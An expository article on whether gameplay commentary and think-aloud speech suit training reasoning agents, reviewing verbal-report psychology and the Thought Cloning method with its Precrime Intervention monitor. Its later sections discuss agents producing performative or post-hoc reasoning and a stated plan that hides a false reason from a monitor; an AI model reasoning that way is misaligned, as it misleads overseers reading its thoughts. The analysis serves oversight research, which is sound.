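# Speech for an audience as training data for agents that reason in words

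## How thinking aloud differs from explaining to an audience

People often talk while they play a game or do a job, and recordings of that talk are one proposed source of training data for AI systems that reason in words. But people talk for different purposes, and the purpose affects what a system could learn from the recording. For example, a player in a survival game comes to a fork in a cave, mutters "left, torch, no, left" to herself, and goes left. When a friend asks a minute later why she went that way, she answers that the left tunnel sloped down and that ore is more common at depth. If she had been streaming, she might have joked to her viewers about how the right-hand tunnel looked.

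All of these remarks are about one left turn. She muttered while choosing. The ore may be the reason she turned, or she may have come up with that reason when her friend asked, and she may not be able to tell which. The joke teaches viewers nothing about tunnels, though it might be the best moment in the video.

A think-aloud report is speech in which a person voices thoughts as they arise during a task, without explaining them to anyone. A player muttering during a game is one example. A post-hoc justification is a reason that someone gives after choosing, and it may not be what led to the choice. Audience-directed narration is speech about one's own activity that is meant to inform, persuade or entertain a listener. It includes jokes made for viewers and much of the commentary in Let's Play videos, which are recordings of people playing games. These categories can overlap, as when a player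 tells viewers the reason for an earlier choice.

An AI agent is a system that takes a series of actions toward a goal, such as steering a character through a game, operating a web browser or repairing a program. One way to build an agent is imitation learning, in which developers train a system to reproduce recorded human behaviour. Imitation learning that copies only actions, such as key presses and mouse movements, is called behavioural cloning. Many current agents also write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act.

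A chain of thought is useful because working through steps helps models with hard problems, and because it can help people oversee them. For oversight, developers want legible reasoning, meaning reasoning in words that a person can follow and check. Someone who reads that an agent is about to delete a failing test can stop it, and an engineer can look for the step at which a plan went wrong. This only works if the words are connected to what the agent does. But a model can produce performative reasoning, text that reads as deliberation although the model has already settled on its answer.

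Recorded speech looks like a natural source of training examples because it pairs words with actions and is plentiful. It therefore matters whether the words people say while acting drive what they do and give their real reasons, and whether a system that imitates such speech would learn to reason or to perform reasoning for an observer. Psychologists were debating the questions about people decades before anyone wanted to train a machine on such speech.

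### Three levels of verbalization

Since the rise of behaviourism, psychologists had distrusted most of what people said about their own thinking. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, objected that their colleagues were lumping together very different kinds of speech. In their account, short-term memory holds the few things a person is attending to at a given moment. People can report what is in it, but not what never entered it, such as the workings of recognition or steps that long practice has made automatic. How much extra work a person does between having a thought and saying it therefore matters, and Ericsson and Simon sorted that work into levels.

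At Level 1, the thought is already in words and the speaker just says it. Someone multiplying 17 by 45 in their head reaches 315 on the way and can say it with almost no extra effort. At Level 2, the speaker is attending to a thought that isn't in words, such as a mental picture of a tile sliding into a gap. Finding words for it takes time but, on Ericsson and Simon's account, doesn't change the course of the thinking.

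Level 3 covers speech that needs further thinking. The speaker may have to report only thoughts of a certain type, or infer something that wasn't in mind before. Requests for reasons and motives usually belong here, because people often act without attending to their reasons. Ericsson and Simon also put "commentary driving" at this level, where drivers report every hazard they notice while they drive. These drivers speak as they act, so speaking during a task is not enough to make a think-aloud report. A streamer who calls out threats for viewers is doing something much closer to commentary driving than to muttering.

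Ericsson and Simon reserve the term thinking aloud for Levels 1 and 2. But people who test the usability of software typically invite all three levels and call the result thinking aloud, as Hertzum and Holmegaard (2013) point out in *Thinking Aloud in the Presence of Interruptions and Time Constraints*.

Even in a laboratory, it takes some effort to get people to think aloud without explaining. In *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*, Ericsson and Simon (1998) advise experimenters to tell participants to concentrate on the task and merely voice their thoughts, and then to give them warm-up exercises. The exercises counter a deeply ingrained expectation, especially among students, that they should explain themselves to whoever is listening. If that is right, people without this training will drift toward explanation by default. Streamers get no such training, and they would lose viewers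 if they stopped explaining.

An older source for the distinction is *Thinking and Speech* (1934), by the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky. He held that thought and word have no fixed connection at the outset and become connected during development. Small children talk to themselves as they play. Between the ages of about three and seven this talk gets shorter, and it eventually goes silent and becomes inner speech. A child doing a puzzle says "fits" without naming the piece, because she knows which piece she is holding. Social speech can't leave out as much. Ericsson and Simon quote Vygotsky's remark that inner speech "appears disconnected and incomplete", and his description of the change to social speech as a transformation into "syntactically articulated speech intelligible to others".

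As far as they knew, Vygotsky never tried to elicit inner speech from adults, so this is a theoretical precursor of their view and not independent evidence for it. Researchers now treat the shortening as a matter of degree. One questionnaire measures condensation, the extent to which inner speech is compressed relative to speech aloud, according to *Inner Speech* in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science.

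### One multiplication, muttered and explained

Ericsson and Simon suggest multiplying 24 by 36 in one's head as a warm-up task. The typical fragments they give are "carry the 2," "fourteen," "one forty four," "let's see," and "seven twenty."

This is almost meaningless to a stranger, but it makes sense to anyone who learned column multiplication at school. The person is multiplying 36 by 24. Four times 6 is 24, so they hold the 4 and carry the 2. Four times 3 is 12, plus the carried 2 is 14, so the first line of the working is 144. Then 20 times 36 is 720, and the two results add up to 864.

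If the same person explained the calculation to a listener, they might say, "I need 24 times 36. It's easiest to split the 24 into 20 and 4, because round numbers are simple to multiply. Twenty 36s are 720, four 36s are 144, and that makes 864."

| Muttered fragment | Step behind it | In the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| "carry the 2" | 4 × 6 = 24 | dropped |
| "fourteen" | 4 × 3 = 12, plus the carried 2 | dropped |
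| "one forty four" | 4 × 36 = 144 | kept, but now after 720 |
| "let's see" | a pause before the tens | dropped |
| "seven twenty" | 20 × 36 = 720 | kept, but now before 144 |
| nothing | no visible step | added: a plan to split 24, and a reason for it |

The explanation is correct, and a pupil would learn far more from it than from the fragments, but it is a poor record of what happened. The person seems to have run a memorised procedure from right to left. The explanation describes a decision to split a number and gives a reason for it, but nothing in the fragments suggests that the person made such a decision. It also omits the hesitation and the carry, where a slip is likely. Thousands of explanations like this one would give a system many plans and reasons to learn from, but hardly any carries.

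In this illustration the explanation comes after the sum. Having to explain while still working can change the thinking itself. According to Ericsson and Simon, the speaker has to unpack compressed thoughts, make clear what each word refers to, and notice and repair sentences that a stranger wouldn't understand. This pushes people toward orderly methods that are easy to communicate. Someone who knew in advance that they would have to explain 24 times 36 might actually split the 24.

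### Whether talking changes the thinking

If this account is right, thinking aloud should not change which problems people solve, but having to give reasons should. In 1980 Ericsson and Simon had only a few direct comparisons. In one, Karpf had 40 people think aloud and 20 work silently while they learned which of two letters the experimenter counted as correct. The groups solved about the same number of problems, but those who thought aloud took roughly 50% longer.

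Gagné and Smith tested the effect of giving reasons with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Players who were asked to state a reason for each move found shorter solutions and later did much better on a harder version with six disks. In a follow-up, Wilder and Harvey found that players who gave their reasons silently improved as much as those who spoke. So the benefit seems to have come from looking for reasons, whether or not anyone heard them.

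Fox, Ericsson and Best tested the theory on a much larger scale in *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?* (2011). They pooled 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants, that compared people who talked during a task with people who did the same task silently. Thinking aloud had almost no effect on performance. Its correlation with performance was r = –.03, which accounts for less than a tenth of one per cent of the variation. People who had to describe or explain their thoughts performed better than silent people. Talking of any kind tended to slow people down.

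Hertzum and Holmegaard report that 47 of the studies tested thinking aloud, on 1,995 people, and 27 tested verbalization that included explanation, on 875. Ericsson helped write both the theory and the test of it, but this is still a lot of evidence by the standards of the field.

Explanation can improve thinking as well as distort it. The players who gave reasons for their disk moves played better. Ericsson and Simon also cite an experiment by Chi and colleagues in which students prompted to explain material to themselves remembered and understood it better than a control group. A person's explanation can misdescribe the thought she just had and still lead her to a better one. People choosing training data may therefore prefer different recordings depending on whether they want a capable agent or an accurate record of human choices.

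The benefit has limits. Hertzum and Holmegaard describe a study in which people fought a simulated forest fire under time pressure, and those who voiced the reasons for their actions did worse than those who didn't have to talk. A fast video game is probably more like the fire than the disks. They also cite work by Wilson and Schooler suggesting that people who must give reasons can switch from looking for the best option to looking for the one with the best reasons. This is a concern for an agent whose explanations will be graded.

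Some researchers argue that thinking aloud can impair performance even in its narrow form. Ali and Peebles (2013), in *Reactivity effects of concurrent verbalisation during a graph comprehension task*, asked 60 students, in four groups of 15, to interpret six line graphs, each relating three variables. One group thought aloud with an experimenter present, and another studied each graph in silence and then said what it showed. The silent group interpreted more graphs correctly. A third group thought aloud alone, to test whether the experimenter's presence had been the distraction. The fourth thought aloud and then gave a summary, to test whether the silent students had gained from stating their conclusions at the end. Neither did noticeably better than the first group, which suggests that the talking itself impaired performance.

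Fifteen people per group is not many to set against the meta-analysis. But effects that run in opposite directions can average out to near zero, as Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989) found in *The validity of verbal protocols*. They gave 24 students four kinds of problem. Thinking aloud raised accuracy by 20 percentage points when students chose between two gambles and lowered it by 14 points when they added three three-digit numbers in their heads. Across all four tasks, there was no significant difference. The addition result fits Ericsson and Simon's warning that talking might disrupt tasks that fill up short-term memory. The gamble result is harder for them to explain, because that task met their conditions for harmless thinking aloud. Russo and colleagues concluded that researchers should check by experiment whether thinking aloud affects each task, rather than rely on the theory.

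Fox and colleagues controlled for whether tasks were mainly visual, and the effect of thinking aloud stayed near zero. It seems that thinking aloud is the least intrusive known way to put thoughts into words, and that it usually doesn't affect performance, although it does on some tasks.

### Reasons that people give afterwards

A person can perform as well as before and still be wrong about why she did what she did. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) make the best-known case that people often are wrong about this. Posing as consumer researchers in a store, they laid out four pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passersby which pair was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most.

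Interviewers then asked the shoppers why they had chosen as they did, and nobody mentioned the position of the stockings. When asked directly whether position might have mattered, almost everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance, as if they had misunderstood the question or were "dealing with a madman". The pairs were identical, so any shopper who explained the choice by a difference in quality was mistaken.

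Nisbett and Wilson argue that people who give reasons for a choice usually rely on a theory, mostly shared with everyone else, about what would make a person choose such a thing. They name the most plausible cause instead of recalling how they decided. On this view, people are right about themselves when the real cause is also the plausible one. Someone who preferred a pair of stockings because it lay on the right might cite its quality, which is a more plausible reason.

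They found the same pattern in an experiment Norman Maier ran in 1931. Two cords hung from a ceiling, too far apart for a person to hold one and reach the other. The hard solution was to tie a weight to one cord and set it swinging. When people were stuck, Maier walked past and casually set a cord in motion, and they typically had the answer within 45 seconds. When questioned persistently, slightly less than a third of them mentioned his hint. A psychology professor described imagining monkeys swinging from trees. That image may well have gone through the professor's mind, but the account left out the moving cord. Maier also showed some people a useless hint before the helpful one. All of them credited the useless hint and denied that the helpful one had played any part.

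Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged limits to their studies. They had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. Some shoppers may have denied that position affected their choice because they didn't want to look silly. And the studies could not show that people are never accurate, since a researcher who interrupted someone in the middle of deciding might get a better answer.

Ericsson and Simon began their reply with a similar concession, accepting the findings but disputing what follows from them. In most of the studies, the relevant thoughts had already left short-term memory by the time participants were questioned. Many of the questions also couldn't be answered from memory at all. For instance, one interviewer asked a participant why he had taken more electric shock than average, but a person who has met none of the other participants can't have stored a comparison with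 them. And when people can give an acceptable answer to a "why" question from general knowledge, they do, because it is less work than searching their memory.

The evidence for speech during a task looked much better. In a card-sorting experiment by Dulany and O'Connell, people stated a rule on each trial and then placed a card. On all but 11 of 34,408 trials, they put the card where they had said they would. This close agreement shows that the words and the action went together, but not that the words produced the action, because a single underlying process could have produced both.

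Thinking aloud would not have revealed the effect of position in the stocking study either. A shopper thinking aloud as she chose would probably have mentioned the feel of the nylon but not the position of the stockings, because she never attended to it. So on Ericsson and Simon's own model, a report can be sincere and accurate about everything the speaker had in mind, yet still omit what determined the choice.

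People can misreport their thoughts even when asked right after a task. Russo and colleagues also had students solve problems silently and report their thoughts immediately afterwards. In all four tasks, these reports showed substantial forgetting or fabrication when compared with the reports students gave while working.

The dispute continues. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article, argues that sceptics have misread the stocking study. It says they expect introspection to reveal the causes of a decision process, when its proper object is the process itself, and that they confuse introspection with reasoning and with looking back. This may well be a good defence of introspection, but it is less help to someone collecting reasons to train an agent on, who wants a stated reason to give the cause.

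### Omission, post-hoc justification and entertainment

Speech for an audience differs from thinking aloud in three ways that matter for training data. Most obviously, speakers leave out what a listener doesn't need, wouldn't follow or shouldn't hear. Ericsson and Simon observe that a chess player who voiced her plans during a match would reveal them to her opponent. A doctor would frighten a patient by voicing every possible diagnosis. People may leave out even more when they write. Ericsson and Simon mention a creativity study in which people who wrote their ideas down evaluated and censored them more than people who spoke.

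Post-hoc justification damages the data differently from omission, because it can fill the gap an omission would leave with something that looks like a cause but isn't. A player can turn left and give her viewers a reason within two seconds, and the recording will look very much like reasoning followed by action. An agent trained on enough of these moments might learn to choose an action first and then write a plausible reason for it.

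The remaining difference is that people speaking to an audience choose some of their words to entertain it. None of the experiments above measured this, since people in laboratories have little reason to be funny, so its effect on what people report is much less certain. The wish to entertain can also change what a speaker does. A player may take the left tunnel because something is more likely to jump out at her there and viewers enjoy that, but she is unlikely to give this as her reason.

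A good think-aloud report avoids most of the justification and entertainment, which is why researchers have started to collect such reports to compare with the written reasoning of AI agents. But it still leaves out some thoughts, and Ericsson and Simon list the gaps themselves. People under a heavy mental load say less or stop talking, so the record is thinnest where the task is hardest. They tend not to voice a thought that leads straight to recognising the right action, as researchers have noticed in chess grandmasters. With practice, people also stop attending to some steps and so stop mentioning them. Ericsson and Simon also left feelings out of the thoughts they set out to study, as Hertzum and Holmegaard note, though unease about a tunnel might be what turns a player away from it.

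Ericsson and Simon report that experts who think aloud still voice planning, evaluation and reasoning, which contribute to their superior performance. But an omission from a report is weak evidence about anything. As the psychologist Karl Duncker put it, "a protocol is relatively reliable only for what it positively contains". The player's "left, torch, no, left" is decent evidence that the torch was on her mind, but it doesn't show whether the slope of the tunnel influenced her turn.

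## Let's Play videos and game commentary

According to *What Are You Bringing to the Table?* (McKitrick, 2023), the Let's Play format took shape around 2007 on the forums of the comedy website Something Awful and soon spread beyond them. *I Suck at This Game* (Mason, 2021) notes that by September 2015 the Swedish player Felix Kjellberg, known as PewDiePie, had become the first person to reach 10 billion views on YouTube. He became famous by playing horror games with absurd, exaggerated narration.

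### Four kinds of comment

Guzdial, Shah and Riedl (2018), in *Towards Automated Let's Play Commentary*, wanted to build a system that could generate this kind of talk, so they first listened to existing examples. They found four main kinds of comment. The most common is reaction, which covers anything related to what is happening on screen. When a character dies, for example, the player might restate what happened, explain why, or play the death down with a joke. The next most common is storytelling, in which the player describes real or made-up events outside the game. One player starts an invented life story by saying he was born without a face at age six.

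Roleplay, in which the player speaks as a character, is much rarer. ASMR (autonomous sensory meridian response) comes last. It is a genre of soft sounds that people usually listen to for relaxation, and players who borrow from it whisper nonsense or make mouth noises.

Guzdial and colleagues also point out that players have to talk almost constantly to keep viewers engaged, even when nothing is happening in the game. At a hard moment when someone thinking aloud might go quiet, a Let's Player may tell a story about his childhood.

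None of the four kinds is planning. "I'll go left" would presumably count as a reaction, because it relates to the game, but so would a joke about the left-hand tunnel. This complicates the plan to train agents on such videos after filtering out off-topic talk. The filter could remove most of the storytelling, but it would keep jokes about the game and reasons made up after a move, because both are on topic.

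The analysis was informal. Guzdial and colleagues write that they watched "hours" of footage, but they don't say how many or give counts for the four kinds. They cite one representative video for each and describe the types as rough. The ranking is probably about right, but it is based on their impressions.

They also ran a small experiment that gives some idea of how loosely the talk follows the screen. They took two 15-minute segments of one popular player's Super Mario Bros. videos, trained simple models on one, and had the models predict the words of each comment in the other from the picture alone. On their scale, 0 is a perfect match and 1 means no words in common. Picking a comment at random scored 0.940, and one of the trained models did worse, at 0.993. Another method scored 0.854, but it pooled the words of ten comments, so the comparison isn't fair.

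Shah, Guzdial and Riedl (2019), in *Automated Let's Play Commentary*, tried again with a neural network and three 25-minute Minecraft videos, each by a different popular player. The network's error was 0.961, where 1 is the worst possible score, and the comments it chose had little to do with the pictures.

Both datasets were tiny, and the models were given single moments without the player's earlier speech, so a modern system would probably do much better. Predicting words from a picture also doesn't show whether the words led to the next action. A player can say "I'm going home" in front of any scenery and then go home. Some of the fragments that Shah and colleagues print are about what the player might do next, such as "can I sneak a crafting bench here" and "gonna go this way". Another, about "big fat thumbs", comes from the part of a video where players usually greet their viewers.

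### Persona and performance

Nguyen (2016), in *Performing as video game players in Let's Plays*, argues that players construct and perform a personality, and disagrees with researchers who have described the videos as showing a player's subjective experience of a game. Viewers come for that personality more than for skill, so mistakes, confusion and fright are good material. Markiplier, a player famous for his loud reactions to horror games, alternates between calm, methodical play and skittishness. Nguyen argues that this contrast makes his fear seem authentic and unscripted. He may well be frightened, but he has a reason to scream louder than he otherwise would, and the recording doesn't show how much of the scream is fright.

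Performed speech can still match what a player does. Nguyen's main example is a video by Geek Remix, in which Stacy and Mari play a dating game aimed at straight men. When the game asks for the capital of Kenya, Mari tells Stacy to look it up and tells the viewers, "We're gonna cheat real quick." The line is partly a joke for the audience, but it also accurately describes what they do next. At another point Stacy says she will pretend that the women working in the game's massage parlour are well paid and respected, to make herself feel better. Nguyen observes that this remark has no effect on play because the game gives the pair no way to act on it.

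Nguyen's argument rests on close reading, so it can't show how often commentary misleads. McKitrick also cites a study by Roth and colleagues, who looked at how players respond when a game's story conflicts with its gameplay. They argue that performance gives researchers "more insight, not less" into those responses. This is plausible, since exaggerated annoyance is easier to notice than mild annoyance. But noticing that a player is annoyed doesn't explain why she made a particular move, such as turning left.

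Audiences can also affect the actions themselves. McKitrick describes Let's Plays on the Something Awful forums in which readers vote on major decisions. In one, based on the war game BattleTech, readers sent in orders for individual fighting machines. A player may then make a move because the forum voted for it, and a system given only the game and the narration would have to attribute the move to something else.

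### Live streams and edited videos

Viewers of a live stream can type messages to the player during the game. A recorded video gives the player more control. McKitrick distinguishes commentary that players record during the game from commentary they add later, while watching the footage.

This difference matters for training data because words spoken over finished footage can't have caused the actions in it. At best, they accurately recall what did. Viewers can't always tell live commentary from commentary recorded afterwards, since players can fake spontaneity, as Nguyen notes. If the commentary was recorded afterwards, someone who matched each sentence to the action that follows it would mistake a later explanation for the reasoning that led to the action.

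Editing can remove actions as well as words. McKitrick describes a Let's Play that turned Animal Crossing, a cute and light-hearted game, into a horror story. Its maker drew a map tile by tile with the game's tailoring tool, but showed readers only the finished map, which had supposedly come from other trapped children. In a Let's Play of the strategy game X-COM, the player did most of the research and base building off screen. Both used still images and text, which are much easier to rearrange than video, but people edit videos too. One player livened up the long drives in Deadly Premonition by cutting in film clips and his thoughts on the films.

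Streamers can't cut anything while they are live, but their viewers interrupt them. *Twitch and Livestreaming as User Experience Platforms* (Chesley and Reimer, 2025) describes a professional streamer called Hiko playing the shooter Valorant in May 2020, before its release. He muses on how the game compares with another shooter after viewers ask, confirms that his eye tracker is on, coordinates tactics with his teammates, and reflects on his own play. The talk with teammates is the part most likely to affect what happens next. The rest may be sincere, but much of it answers viewers' questions. A viewer who asks why he made a move invites the kind of explanation that Ericsson and Simon distinguished from thinking aloud.

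### Let's Plays as evidence of thought

Chesley and Reimer nevertheless think streams are useful to usability researchers. Streamers are "strongly incentivized" to talk through what they do and have had far more practice at it than most participants in product tests.

Streams can also include evidence besides speech. Hiko's eye tracker shows viewers where he is looking, and another streamer displays the buttons she presses. Such records could expose some false reasons, such as when a player credits the map for a retreat but never looked at it. Chesley and Reimer make a theoretical argument and do not test whether streamers' reasons are accurate. They recommend combining what streamers say with other data.

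Pellicone, Weintrop and colleagues (2022) turned the genre into a research method in *Playing Aloud*. In an ordinary think-aloud playtest, players describe what they are doing to a facilitator, which can spoil their immersion in the game. In "Play Aloud" testing, they act as streamers and voice their thoughts, feelings and experiences. The researchers tried this with young players of the game HEX of the Turtle Islands and concluded that it gave useful insight into the players' experience, in a form that suited games and the way young people play them.

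This supports using the method to improve games, but a designer needs less information than an agent's developer does. If several players groan at the same menu, the designer should look at the menu, even if some groaned for show. The developer would want to know why the players then pressed the buttons they did.

Mason studied what happens when people make these videos. Nineteen students in two university literature classes each recorded two Let's Plays. The first showed their initial encounter with a game or other digital text, and Mason told them to say whatever came to mind. The second, made at the end of term, was a planned "expert" video, which Mason encouraged them to script. They also wrote a short reflection on each video.

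Fourteen of the 19 mentioned feeling self-conscious or anxious while recording the first video. One found that her focus was "less on the game and more so on myself as a performer". Another, Ashley, barely spoke. She wrote that she had held back from swearing, made only some of the comments she wanted to, and used humour to make the video more interesting. The instructions had asked for a stream of consciousness, but her sense of an audience changed what she said.

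However, some of the talk looks like real problem-solving. One student played Celeste, a game of difficult jumps up a mountain, and died repeatedly while trying to use a glowing gem. The student wondered aloud whether the gem allowed a second dash in mid-air, concluded that it did, and said the next step was to "fall through and dash to the right". The next attempt also failed. The student complained of pressing the button too early, and then made the jump. The student had voiced a question, a guess, a plan and a diagnosis while still working on the problem. Between these remarks, the student also growled and called the whole thing embarrassing.

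The same student later wrote about talking through each screen to keep communicating with the audience, and thought this "actually helped my process". This is one person's impression, but it fits the experiments in which people solved a puzzle better when they had to give reasons for their moves. An audience can apparently prompt useful planning as well as showing off.

Mason expected to learn about thinking, but found so much anxiety and frustration that the article proposes calling the exercise a "think-and-feel-aloud". Feelings may matter to an agent's developer too, because a player who has just died six times may rush the seventh jump out of frustration rather than by plan. Silence is harder to use because a recording doesn't show the reason for it. Ashley first blamed hers on nerves, but later thought the game's constant dialogue had left her little room to speak, and she may also have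 been thinking hard.

With the scripted videos, one student found it difficult to read and play at once, and another regretted rushing to make the video more entertaining instead of pausing to think.

The students knew that Mason would assess their work, and several were new to games, so experienced streamers are probably less nervous than they were. The streamers may also be better at performing.

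### Shoutcasters

Some game commentary comes from shoutcasters, the sportscasters of competitive video gaming, who aren't playing themselves. To learn how AI systems should explain themselves to people, Dodge, Penney and colleagues (2017), in *How the Experts Do It*, studied 16 shoutcasters working in pairs in ten professional tournament games of the strategy game StarCraft II. They filtered out jokes and other irrelevant talk, then sorted the remaining 1,024 explanations by the question or questions each one answered.

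| Question answered | Explanations | Share of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| What is happening, or what did the player do? | 595 | 58% |
| What could happen? | 376 | 37% |
| How should one play? | 233 | 23% |
| How good was that action? | 112 | 11% |
| Why did the player do that? | 27 | 3% |
| Why didn't the player do something else? | 6 | under 1% |

The shortage of reasons surprised Dodge and colleagues, because an earlier study had found that "why" was the explanation people most wanted from automated systems. They suggest that StarCraft fans may know the game too well to need reasons. Casters may also lack the time, since explaining why a player did something requires connecting an earlier moment to the present one while the match continues. Casters often said what was happening and what might come next instead, or gave a rule of thumb that implied a reason.

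When casters do give a reason, they infer it from outside. They can also see the whole map, whereas each player sees only what is near their own units. Casters switched to a single player's view 36 times, mostly to check what the player had learned from scouting. One caster says of a player that "he knows he can't fight Neeb front on right now". The caster may well be right, since he knows the game, but he can't ask the player during the match.

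A system could learn a lot about StarCraft from this commentary, including what tends to happen next, but it would pair the caster's words with the players' actions. A Let's Player seems better placed because she is explaining her own play. But if Nisbett and Wilson are right, she may often be guessing at her own reasons, much as the caster guesses at the players' reasons.

### A stretch of commentary, line by line

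In the invented transcript below, a player explores a cave while streaming a survival game. "Yes" in the last column means only that her words came before the action and fit it. She may have decided what to do before she spoke.

| What she says | What she does next | Could the words have guided it? |
|---|---|---|
| "Welcome back! Last time, a chicken killed me." | Walks into the cave | No. This is a greeting and a joke. |
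| "Two torches left, so I'll check the left side and go home." | Turns left | Yes. She states a limit and a plan. |
| "My cousin got lost in a real cave once." | Keeps walking | No. The story fills a quiet stretch. |
| "No, no, no!" | Backs around a corner, away from a skeleton | Probably not. The skeleton explains both the cry and the retreat. |
| "I backed up because it can't shoot around corners." | Stays behind the corner | Yes, although she offers it as the reason for the previous move. |
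| "Chat says dig down. Fine, we're digging down." | Digs down | Yes, but her viewers made the choice. |
| Nothing | Blocks a stream of lava just in time | No. There are no words. |
| "And that's what we call skill." | Picks up some ore | No. She is boasting about the lava. |

A filter for off-topic talk would remove the mention of the cousin and perhaps the greeting. It would probably keep the boast, because the boast is about the game. It would also keep the remark about corners, which might be why she backed away and could well be why she stayed put. No filter could add the missing thought about the lava, which was probably her most important decision.

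## Thought Cloning, the proposal to imitate people who talk while they act

In *Thought Cloning*, Hu and Clune (2023) proposed training agents on both what people do and what they say while doing it. Behavioural cloning would use only the actions, such as the key presses behind a Let's Play video. Hu and Clune point out that online video holds millions of hours of people talking while they play games or do other tasks, and they describe this speech as "revealing the thinking behind their actions". They argue that an agent trained on it could learn to think as well as to behave.

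One example in Thought Cloning is a Minecraft player who says she needs to gather wood for a shelter before nightfall, and walks toward a tree. An agent that copies only her movements has to work out for itself why she went to the tree. If it also copies what she says, it might learn to plan for nightfall, and might still do so on a map where wood is hard to find.

Hu and Clune also expect the usual safety benefits of reasoning that people can read, such as being able to stop a self-driving car that thinks about running a red light. People could also replace a bad thought with a better one. This works only if the thoughts drive the actions, so Hu and Clune designed an agent that acts on what it has just written.

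### The two generators and the loss

The agent has two neural networks. At each timestep, the Thought Generator writes a short sentence based on the agent's mission, all observations so far and its earlier thoughts. The Action Generator then chooses an action based on the mission, the observations and the new sentence.

The training data are recordings that give an observation, a thought and an action for every timestep. Training adjusts both networks to make this sum, called the loss, as small as possible:

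Σₜ [ −α log πᵤ(thₜ | m, o₁…oₜ, th₁…thₜ₋₁) − log πₗ(aₜ | m, o₁…oₜ, thₜ) ]

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Σₜ | add up over every timestep t of a recording |
| m | the mission, in words |
| o₁…oₜ | everything the agent has observed up to now |
| thₜ | the recorded thought at this timestep |
| th₁…thₜ₋₁ | the earlier thoughts |
| aₜ | the recorded action at this timestep |
| πᵤ | the probability that the Thought Generator gave to the recorded thought |
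| πₗ | the probability that the Action Generator gave to the recorded action |
| α | how heavily thoughts count relative to actions (Hu and Clune used 2) |

The vertical bar means "given". Each −log term is a penalty, which is zero when the network assigned a probability of 1 to what the recording shows and grows as that probability falls. With base-2 logarithms, the penalty is in bits, so a network that gave the recorded action a 50% chance receives a penalty of one bit.

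Thought Cloning penalizes the agent for failing to predict what the person said, and for failing to predict what the person did given what they said. Neither penalty depends on whether the person's words were true or led them to act.

### A million trajectories from a talking solver

Hu and Clune trained on BabyAI rather than video. BabyAI is a simulated grid of nine rooms containing coloured balls, keys, boxes and doors. The agent sees only the seven-by-seven patch of squares in front of it and cannot see through walls. It gets missions such as "put a key next to the blue ball and pick up the green key", which can take hundreds of steps.

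BabyAI comes with a solver, a program that completes any mission by following hand-written rules. Hu and Clune used fixed rules to translate the solver's internal state into English. If the solver was about to open a red door to explore, the thought for that step was "open red door to explore". They produced one million trajectories this way.

Thought Cloning added noise to imitate the messiness of online video. Each timestep had a 1% chance of a random thought being inserted, along with one to six random actions.

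They then tested agents on missions that the agents hadn't seen in training. The figures below are averages over five training runs, with standard deviations.

| Method | Parameters | Training episodes | Missions solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thought Cloning | 82.5 million | 1 million, with thoughts | 96.2% ± 0.8 |
| Behavioural cloning | 20.6 million | 1 million | 91.2% ± 0.9 |
| Behavioural cloning, larger network and more data | 83.9 million | 2 million | 92.7% ± 1.0 |
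| Thought Cloning's design without the penalty on thoughts | 82.5 million | 1 million | 65.5% ± 12.4 |

The last row is an ablation of Thought Cloning that has the same two networks but doesn't train the first to produce the solver's sentences. Hu and Clune regard it as the fairest control, but it did so much worse than plain behavioural cloning that it may simply have trained badly. The larger behavioural-cloning network with twice the data is a tougher comparison. It failed on 7.3% of missions, compared with 3.8% for Thought Cloning.

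The advantage grew on missions longer or more complicated than those in training. When Hu and Clune replaced the agent's own thoughts with the solver's, the agent did almost perfectly even on the hardest missions. They concluded that the Thought Generator was the bottleneck and that vast amounts of human thought data should improve it. The experiment shows that better thoughts lead to better actions. But because the solver's thoughts were close to ideal, it doesn't show whether streamers' remarks would also be better than the agent's own thoughts.

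Reading the agent's thoughts also helped Hu and Clune fix it. In an early version, the Action Generator always trained on the solver's thoughts. During one test, the agent mistakenly decided at step 53 to pick up a blue box and kept trying until the episode ended at step 2,880. Hu and Clune realised that it had never practised recovering from a wrong thought. Switching abruptly to training on its own thoughts produced nonsense such as "pickup door door", so they switched gradually, which worked.

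### Stopping the agent on its stated plans

Hu and Clune call their safety mechanism Precrime Intervention. A monitor reads each of the agent's thoughts and, if one contains a forbidden plan, halts the agent before it can carry out the plan. People can change the rules without retraining the agent.

They separately tested three rules, which forbade the agent to touch anything red, to pick up any ball, and to pick up the object its mission told it to pick up. The last rule is the hardest test, because the agent has learned to do what the monitor forbids. Across five runs, the intervention eliminated almost all forbidden behaviour under every rule.

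"Thought Cloning" reports how often the agent announced an action before taking it, excluding ordinary movement. The agent did so almost every time, even on missions far outside the training data.

This is good evidence that the agent's words predicted what it would do. It is weaker evidence about the agent's reasons, because the monitor only had to detect a plan. "Pick up the ball" triggers the rule whatever purpose the agent gives. The wording also came from a small set of templates, which makes a forbidden plan much easier to spot than it would be in a streamer's casual speech, such as "ooh, I'm having that".

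### What the solver could not get wrong

In these data, every thought outside the inserted noise was a translation of the state that produced the solver's next action, so the words matched the causes of action by construction. They contained no errors from forgetting the reason for an action, such as opening a door, or from inventing a better-sounding reason for viewers.

The experiment contained no post-hoc justifications, which pair a sensible action with a sensible sentence that does not explain it. Its noise came from random segments, each of which paired a random thought with random behaviour. If the segments' lengths were evenly spread between one and six actions, they made up about 3% of the steps.

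Hu and Clune present their use of synthetic data as a proof of concept, and they expect the method to "truly shine" on internet-scale recordings. They also warn that agents might inherit human flaws, including "false yet persuasive rationalizations". They respond that alignment techniques are improving and that people can stop a flawed thought before the agent acts on it. That works if the flaw shows up in the stated plan. But if an agent announces a harmless left turn and gives a false reason for it, a person checking the plan would find nothing to stop.

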